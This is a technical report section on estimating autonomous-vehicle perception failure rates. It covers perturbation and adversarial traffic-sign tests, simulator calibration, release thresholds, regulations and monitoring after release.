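The most extensive comparison so far is *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 study from Munich. The researchers ran 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations on recorded data, then on the computers of a Volkswagen Passat, and finally while the car was driving. They tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands and a separate system that groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them.

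The recorded drive lasted 128 seconds and produced 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR scans. For the camera system, the team measured how far each perturbation moved the steering command from its value on the clean image. For the LiDAR system, they measured the share of the original detections that remained after perturbation.

They then checked whether the car's computers could apply each perturbation within 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 milliseconds per LiDAR scan. Five camera perturbations and 11 LiDAR perturbations were too slow. Camera fog took 288 milliseconds, and two physical models of LiDAR snow took more than 20 seconds per scan. The road tests therefore left out camera fog and simulated LiDAR fog mainly by deleting points at random, with some false points added near the car.

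The road was a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The team drove parts of it at 20 km/h, starting with the strongest version of each perturbation and trying weaker ones only after a failure. In 119 runs, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations caused at least one failure. The failures included collisions, bad turns, and steering that swung too wildly for the run to start.

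The effect on recorded data was a poor guide to what happened on the road:

| Perturbation | Effect on recorded data | Result at full strength on the road |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter on the camera image | Typical steering error of 18 degrees | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Raindrops added to the camera image | Typical steering error of 51 degrees | Completed the route |
| Uniform noise in LiDAR positions | 94% of detections survived | Collision after 10% of the route |
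| Randomly thinned LiDAR points | 74% of detections survived | Completed the route |

(The steering errors are root-mean-square angles of the steering wheel. All figures for recorded data are averages over the severity levels.)

Each road result in the table comes from a single run, since the team drove each perturbation once at each severity they tried. One completed run is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, so some of these results might well change if the team repeated the runs.

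Overall, steering error on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation for lost LiDAR detections was 0.40. Results from single runs are noisy, which tends to lower such correlations, so the true relation may be stronger.

The team also reports that none of the five camera settings with the largest steering errors were among the five that failed most often on the road. This comparison means little because each setting was run only once, so every failure rate is either 0% or 100% and dozens of settings tie for the highest.

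The LiDAR results fit the earlier finding that the number of missed frames is not very informative unless their order is also known. In completed runs, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres on average. But the researchers saw vehicles briefly vanish and reappear, which could repeatedly change the planner's path or hide a parked car when the planner needed to account for it.

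### Real rain, sun and mud

The same team tested the camera network in real conditions, with three runs in each. They also tested a version they had retrained on perturbed images.

| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
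| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network completed its run with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The artificial test seems to have given false confidence, but the comparison is imperfect. There was only one run with artificial drops at that strength, and the runs with real drops used the full street, which is longer and has one more curve.

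The table also shows how much a software change can affect the failure rate. Retraining the network without changing its design raised the number of completed runs in bad conditions from 1 of 12 to 12 of 12, so a failure rate measured before retraining would have been badly wrong afterwards. A tester can't assume that later changes will also be improvements.

Even 12 completed runs out of 12 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The team also trained and tested the network on the same street, so it might do worse elsewhere.

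### Attacks on production cars

Road tests of altered signs have produced very different success rates. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, covers four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) and used each method to design one pattern against each of two detectors, making six patterns. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car.

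They drove each combination three times, in sunshine on the roof of a car park. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, the pattern hid a stop sign every time. The patterns' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for detectors that the patterns weren't designed to fool.

These two averages measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the road test counted whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. The ranking of the attacks also changed on the road. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but never worked on these cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

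Three failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so the 28 combinations could include some patterns that work fairly often. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which gave them much longer to find each sign than they would have on a normal road.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The researchers think part of the explanation is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They tested this on four cars by showing each one a sign for one to three seconds while it was parked, hiding the sign for up to a minute, and then driving the car past where the sign had been. Three still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds, but these cars kept it in memory until they had passed its position.

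To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A faked sign has to work only once. Suppose an approach has *m* such moments, and let *h*ⱼ be the probability of hiding a real sign at moment *j* and *a*ⱼ the probability that a fake one fools the car. If the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P(\text{faked}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

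If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, hiding the sign works 3% of the time because the attack must succeed at all five, while faking one works 97% of the time because it only has to succeed once.

The outcomes at different moments are probably not independent, because a pattern that works in one frame often works in the next. If each attack either succeeds at every moment or fails at every moment, hiding and faking both work 50% of the time. But hiding can never be easier than faking when *h*ⱼ and *a*ⱼ are equal, however the outcomes are correlated. Hiding has to succeed at every moment, so its chance of working is at most the chance at the hardest moment, while faking has to succeed only once, so its chance is at least the chance at the easiest moment.

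A faster car has fewer chances to store a sign. If it can detect the sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. If a pattern has a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance, and the chances are independent, it would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The car-park results may therefore understate the danger of hiding attacks at normal speeds.

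All the attacks also failed on the one car without memory, and both successes were on a car that had it, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The patterns may have transferred poorly to the cars' detectors.

A test that leaves out the car's memory of detected signs tends to overestimate how often the car misses real signs and underestimate how often it acts on false ones. This is also true for natural perturbations. Brief glare does little harm if the car has already stored the sign, but a shop logo that looks like a speed limit for one second can stay in memory until the car has passed the logo.

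In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested faked signs on two production cars. They drove past each setup ten times and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. One car showed a 5 km/h speed limit, and the other showed a warning about children crossing.

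The memory argument predicts the contrast with 6.7%, but the two studies also used different patterns and probably different cars. A car that displays a sign on its dashboard would not necessarily brake for it, so a tester would need separate failure events for missing a sign, displaying a false one and braking for a false one.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an earlier test on a track in Israel's Negev desert. About 40% of the altered speed-limit signs fooled a production car's sign recognition at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. The team had started with about 1,500 designs and printed only some of those that did best in indoor tests, so this figure doesn't represent the success rate of a typical altered sign.

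The 40% also depends on how failure is defined. The team counted an attack as unsuccessful if the car didn't react to the sign, but a tester interested in missed speed limits would count that as a failure of the car. Attacks that worked did so on almost every lap, so the number of different signs matters more than the number of laps.

### Calibrating a simulator with paired drives

A tester can calibrate a simulator by recreating real encounters in it and running the same software version on each encounter and its recreation. The tester can then measure how far the simulated results differ from the real ones and use those differences to correct a much larger set of simulations.

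Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a statistical technique called control variates. With *F*ᵢ as the real result of pair *i*, *G*ᵢ as its simulated result and *G*′ⱼ as the results of additional simulations, the estimate from *n* pairs and *k* additional simulations is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

The weight β determines how strongly the simulations influence the estimate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs, and the tracker loses the sign in 4.0% of the real encounters and 3.2% of their simulated copies. It also loses the sign in 3.0% of 100,000 additional simulations. With β = 1 for simplicity, the estimate for the road is 4.0% − 3.2% + 3.0% = 3.8%. The simulator's figure of 3.0% would have been too low, and the real encounters alone would have given 4.0%, with a larger random error.

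The size of the improvement depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance falls to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, combined real drives with runs in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. For the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995. Using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 additional simulations, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations hardly helped.

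The car result is encouraging for simulators built from real recordings, but it concerns an average distance, not perception errors. The formula also assumes that the pairs and the additional simulations come from the same mix of conditions as the road. This may not hold, because companies often record more of the drives they find interesting, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a similar correction for robots, with a cautious version that also uses the confidence interval from the real trials alone. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the results, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

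### Why calibration doesn't reach one in a million

Suppose a car fails in one encounter in a million both on the road and in the simulator, and the simulator reproduces half of the real failures. The correlation is then 0.5, and even unlimited simulations would reduce the variance by only 25%. If the simulator reproduced 90% of the failures, the reduction would be 81%. Measuring the rate to within 10% would then take about 19 million real encounters instead of 100 million. The tester would also need to see many real failures to know that the correlation was that high.

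Safety margins give more information per drive, because every encounter has one. With the stop-sign margin defined earlier, the tester can choose an allowance δ, such as 8 metres, and count a simulated encounter as a failure if its margin is below δ. A real failure then requires either a simulated margin below δ or a simulator that overstates the margin by more than δ:

$$p_{\text{road}} \le P(\text{simulated margin} < \delta) + P(\text{overstatement} > \delta)$$

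Simulation can make the uncertainty in the first term very small, as long as the simulated conditions match those on the road. Estimating the second term requires real drives. If the tester fixes δ in advance and none of 1,000 independent pairs exceeds it, the 95% upper bound on that term is 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million pairs, as many real encounters as a failure-free road test would need to establish the same bound. To get there with fewer pairs, the tester has to assume something about how the simulator's largest errors are distributed.

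## Using the estimate in a release decision

A bound on how often a car misses stop signs is of little use until someone sets a maximum acceptable rate. Safety limits usually refer to harm per hour or per mile, so the tester has to convert a limit on deaths or injuries into a limit on perception failures per encounter.

### From deaths per hour to missed signs

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit for fully automated vehicles of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death in 300 million miles, a little more than a quarter of the 2024 US rate.

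A car can kill people in many ways, so missed stop signs can use up only part of that allowance. The tolerated failure rate per encounter is

$$p_{\text{tol}} = \frac{s\,H}{\lambda\,u\,h}$$

with these inputs:

| Input | Example value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, the limit on deaths | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Regulation |
| *s*, the share allowed for missed stop signs | 3% | The developer's division of the risk among hazards |
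| λ, stop signs met per hour | 30 | Maps and driving logs |
| *u*, the chance that nothing else stops the car after a miss | 5% | Closed-loop tests with deliberately deleted detections |
| *h*, the chance of a death if the car runs the sign | 1 in 10,000 | Traffic counts and crash records |

The tolerated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 50,000 encounters. Only *H* comes from a published document. The other values are guesses for this example, and the tolerated rate is as sensitive to each of them as it is to *H*. If the fallbacks failed half the time instead of one time in 20, the tolerated rate would drop to one in 500,000.

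The tester has to estimate *u* and *h* for the encounters in which perception fails, because those encounters are not typical. If most misses happen on wet nights, for example, cross traffic will need longer to brake, and *h* will be higher than at an average junction.

### When the backup fails for the same reason

Suppose a car detects stopped vehicles with a camera and a LiDAR, and each misses one vehicle in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same vehicle once in a million encounters.

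Now suppose that 1% of encounters take place in dense fog, where each sensor misses 5% of vehicles, and that each misses 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses about one in 1,000 overall. But the share of encounters in which both miss is

$$0.01 \times 0.05^2 + 0.99 \times 0.0005^2 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

which is 25 times the first answer. Even this assumes that the misses are independent within the fog, although a black car in the thickest fog is hard for both sensors. If the two sensors always missed the same vehicles, the joint rate would be one in 1,000. Separate tests of the camera and the LiDAR would give the same results in all three cases.

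A map used as a backup for the camera can miss the same stop signs the camera does. Glare doesn't affect the map, but a temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from it, and is also more likely than a permanent sign to be crooked, dirty or half hidden, which makes it harder for the camera to detect. A human driver is a poor backup against low sun, which dazzles the driver as well as the camera. Under the EU rules, a remote operator of a fully automated vehicle can ask it to stop but may not drive it.

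The tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring *u* directly. In a closed-loop test, the software deletes the sign from the camera's detections, and the tester counts how often the car crosses the line. If the car stops in all of 59 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the backups fail at most 5% of the time. The deletions have to happen in the conditions that cause real misses, such as fog and roadworks, or the result will be too favourable.

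### A stop-sign campaign from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a car in one city and has accepted the limit of 20 missed signs per million encounters. An encounter counts as a failure if the tracker isn't following the sign when the car reaches its stopping distance, or loses the sign before the car has stopped. The developer uses driving logs and street surveys to divide the city's encounters into four conditions. "Defaced" here means covered in graffiti, dirt or old stickers, with no intent to fool a car.

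The tester runs 440,000 independent simulated encounters in each condition, and none fails. The upper bound on the failure rate in each condition, at 98.75% confidence, is

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.0125)}{440{,}000} \approx 9.96 \times 10^{-6}$$

Each of the four bounds has at most a 1.25% chance of being too low, so all four hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table show each bound multiplied by the condition's share of encounters.

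| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per million, if no trial fails | Misses per million, if 5% of defaced signs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| Rain or darkness | 8% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fog or low sun | 1.9% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Defaced sign | 0.1% | 0.01 | 50.7 |
| Total | 100% | 9.96 | 60.7 |

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the total failure rate is about 10 per million, half the limit. The campaign takes 1.76 million trials, whereas 300,000 trials drawn from the city's own mix of conditions would give the same overall bound. The extra trials give every condition the same bound, so the total doesn't depend on how common each condition is. It stays the same even if fog turns out to be five times as common as the logs suggest.

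Suppose the car misses 5% of defaced signs. These misses alone come to 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 per million, so the car would exceed the limit of 20 per million even if it never failed in the other conditions. (The table has 50.7 because it uses the upper bound.) The other three conditions take up about half of that limit, so the upper bound for defaced signs would have to fall to about 1% for the car to pass.

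The developer could retrain the detector, restrict the car to streets where a crew has checked the signs, or account for how often the map makes the car stop after the detector misses a sign. The limit of 20 misses per million encounters assumed that the fallbacks fail 5% of the time, which allows one unrecovered miss per million. Paint on a sign doesn't affect the map, so the map might fail after only 0.5% of the misses caused by defaced signs. Those signs would then add about 0.25 unrecovered misses per million and the other conditions 0.5. The total would be below one, so the car would pass. Showing that the map is that reliable takes 598 independent misses in which the car always stops. The campaign has already produced about 22,000 misses that could be rerun with the map switched on, though many may come from similar signs and so not be independent.

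The result also depends on how common defaced signs are. If the 0.1% came from finding ten defaced signs in 10,000 inspections, the 95% upper bound on their share is 0.17%, and a 5% miss rate on them would add as many as 85 misses per million signs. Inspecting more signs would then be more useful than running more simulations.

Finally, the tester has to allow for the difference between simulation and the road. If the failure rate on the road could be twice the simulated one, even the campaign with no failures gives a bound of 20 per million. That is the whole allowance, so there is no margin for conditions the test omitted.

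### What rules and standards require

None of the main rules and standards sets a failure rate for perception. The EU's limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour comes closest, but it covers the whole vehicle and appears in a footnote. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services. Confirming the EU limit on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or almost seven years for 1,500 cars each driving eight hours a day.

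The European Commission requires manufacturers to demonstrate that perception has "adequate robustness" against faulty sensor data and bad environmental conditions, but it doesn't define "adequate". It does set numbers for particular manoeuvres. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A car that passes such a test in all ten runs could still fail about a quarter of the time.

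The same regulation has detailed requirements for simulators. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness physical tests. The manufacturer has to:

- compare the simulator with the real world, using measures such as detection rate, and justify the mismatch it accepts
- find out which parameters affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add a safety margin to match
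- report the variance of any random models and be able to repeat a run exactly
- keep every simulator version that produced evidence for approval.

The manufacturer must justify how large a mismatch is acceptable, and the authority assesses that justification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with automated valet parking. The approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for parking systems. The amendment did not change the 10⁻⁷ figure or the simulator requirements.

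At the UN, a vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, which the United Nations (2026) sent to those countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start bringing into national law, in whole or in part. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

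According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed tests and pass marks than on a safety case and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Work on a second phase is under way, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists October 2026 papers on simulator credibility and on driving systems that consist of a single AI model.

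Industry standards also leave the number to the developer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't read a sign in glare. It covers how to evaluate the remaining risk, whether to recommend release and what to watch for afterwards. Its planned successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. The draft excludes cybersecurity threats, so it probably doesn't cover signs altered to deceive a car.

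ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and testing. UL 4600, an American standard (third edition 2023), lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for perception.

### What a reviewer should look for

Since the rules leave so much to the developer's argument, a lot depends on the person who checks it.

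| What the report should contain | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The failure event and its unit | A percentage with no "per frame" or "per encounter" |
| The exact software, sensor and simulator versions | A product name only, or test dates on both sides of an update |
| How often each perturbation occurs, and the source | The same number of trials at every severity level |
| The number of independent scenes or drives | Millions of runs, but no count of scenes |
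| Failures, trials and an upper bound with its confidence level | "No failures observed" as the main result |
| The planned number of trials, and which cases engineers used for fixes | An odd total, or identical cases before and after a fix |
| Weights and repeated runs, if the tester used importance sampling | The share of failing runs presented as the failure rate |
| Results for each condition | A single overall average |
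| Paired real and simulated drives | Only scores for how realistic the images look |
| Backup performance in the conditions that cause misses | Two sensors' failure rates multiplied together |
| What an attacker knows, may change and may try | "Robust to adversarial attack" with no details |
| The operating domain, and which changes require a new test | A result with no roads, weather or expiry conditions |

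A reviewer can also pick a few failed trials at random and ask the developer to replay them. If the developer can't reproduce the failures, the records are probably too poor to support the rest of the report. If no trial has failed, the reviewer can ask the developer to run one with the camera blinded, to check that the test counts it as a failure.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argued in comments to NHTSA that someone independent should assess these safety claims. Otherwise, the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough, and the safety case becomes a documentation exercise.

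### Revising the estimate after release

Suppose the simulated defaced signs were too easy to read. The campaign found no failures, but on the road the cars miss 5% of defaced signs. The developer releases 100 cars, and each meets 200 stop signs a day. After 15 days, the cars have had 300,000 encounters, about 300 of them with defaced signs, and have missed about 15 of those signs. The pre-release bound of 10 misses per million encounters allows an average of at most three misses in 300,000. If the bound were right, the chance of 15 or more misses would be less than one in a million.

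The tester can then replace the simulated rate for defaced signs with the observed one, 15 in 300, which has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The tester can also use the logs to re-estimate how often each condition occurs and how often the fallbacks stop the car. If defaced signs make up 0.3% of encounters, their contribution triples, which the tester can calculate without running new trials.

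This works only if the tester can find the misses. A car that misses a sign at braking distance often detects it a moment later, which reveals the miss, and comparing the logs with a map will reveal other misses. If these checks catch only half of the misses, the tester has to double the observed count. If the tester observes no misses, the upper bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

Before release, the tester should write down the expected number of misses in each condition and the count that would trigger an investigation or a pause. The European Commission requires a similar check, in which the manufacturer must show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. The manufacturer must also report critical events, such as collisions with injuries, without delay. The periodic figures are rates per hour or kilometre. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to include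 mileage in any US reporting rules too.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission test of near-miss indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. An operator can use these indicators to decide where to look, but they don't replace a count of missed signs, because a car can miss a sign at an empty junction without a near miss.

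### What a software update does to old evidence

After an update, testers can use the old version's failure counts, attack results and misses recorded on the road to choose what to test next, but these don't bound the new version's failure rate.

Some evidence still applies after the detector is retrained. The frequency of fog and defaced signs and the chance that running a stop sign leads to a death don't depend on the software. Tests of the fallbacks remain useful if the fallbacks haven't changed, although the new detector may miss signs in situations where the map is less reliable. At least part of the comparison between simulator and road needs repeating, because a retrained network may respond differently to the simulator's images.

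Rerunning the four-condition campaign takes 1,000 machines about five hours at ten seconds per trial, so computing time is no reason to skip it after an update. If engineers have studied the old scenes, the tester also needs new ones, which are harder to supply than computing time. For road data, the tester has to keep a separate count for each software version. The EU rules make this easier by requiring each recorded event to identify the software that was running.

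### Whether one number should decide

A developer that commits to a fixed limit before testing, such as 20 misses per million, will find it harder to explain away a result of 60 under pressure to launch. Setting a limit also forces the developer to state assumptions, such as the share of defaced signs, that could stay vague in a general argument for safety. Consumer Reports makes a related criticism of the UN draft, which expects a car to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Without objective criteria, neither manufacturers nor regulators can show whether a car meets that standard.

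The argument against using this limit is that it looks more exact than it is. The tolerated rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ depends partly on the share of risk for stop signs, the chance that the fallbacks fail and the chance of a death. If each of these three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 7 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who needs to pass could adjust any of these inputs. An average can also hide a danger that falls on a few people, for example if most of the misses happen at one school crossing.

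If the upper bound on the failure rate exceeds the limit, the developer shouldn't release the car until it has fixed the problem or found better evidence. A bound below the limit isn't enough to justify release, and the car should still have to pass other checks, including a maximum failure rate for each condition. In the stop-sign campaign, a developer who assumed defaced signs made up 0.01% of encounters instead of 0.1% would have calculated a total of about 15 misses per million, and the car would have passed the overall limit. A 1% maximum for each condition would still have stopped the release, because the car missed 5% of defaced signs regardless of how common they were.
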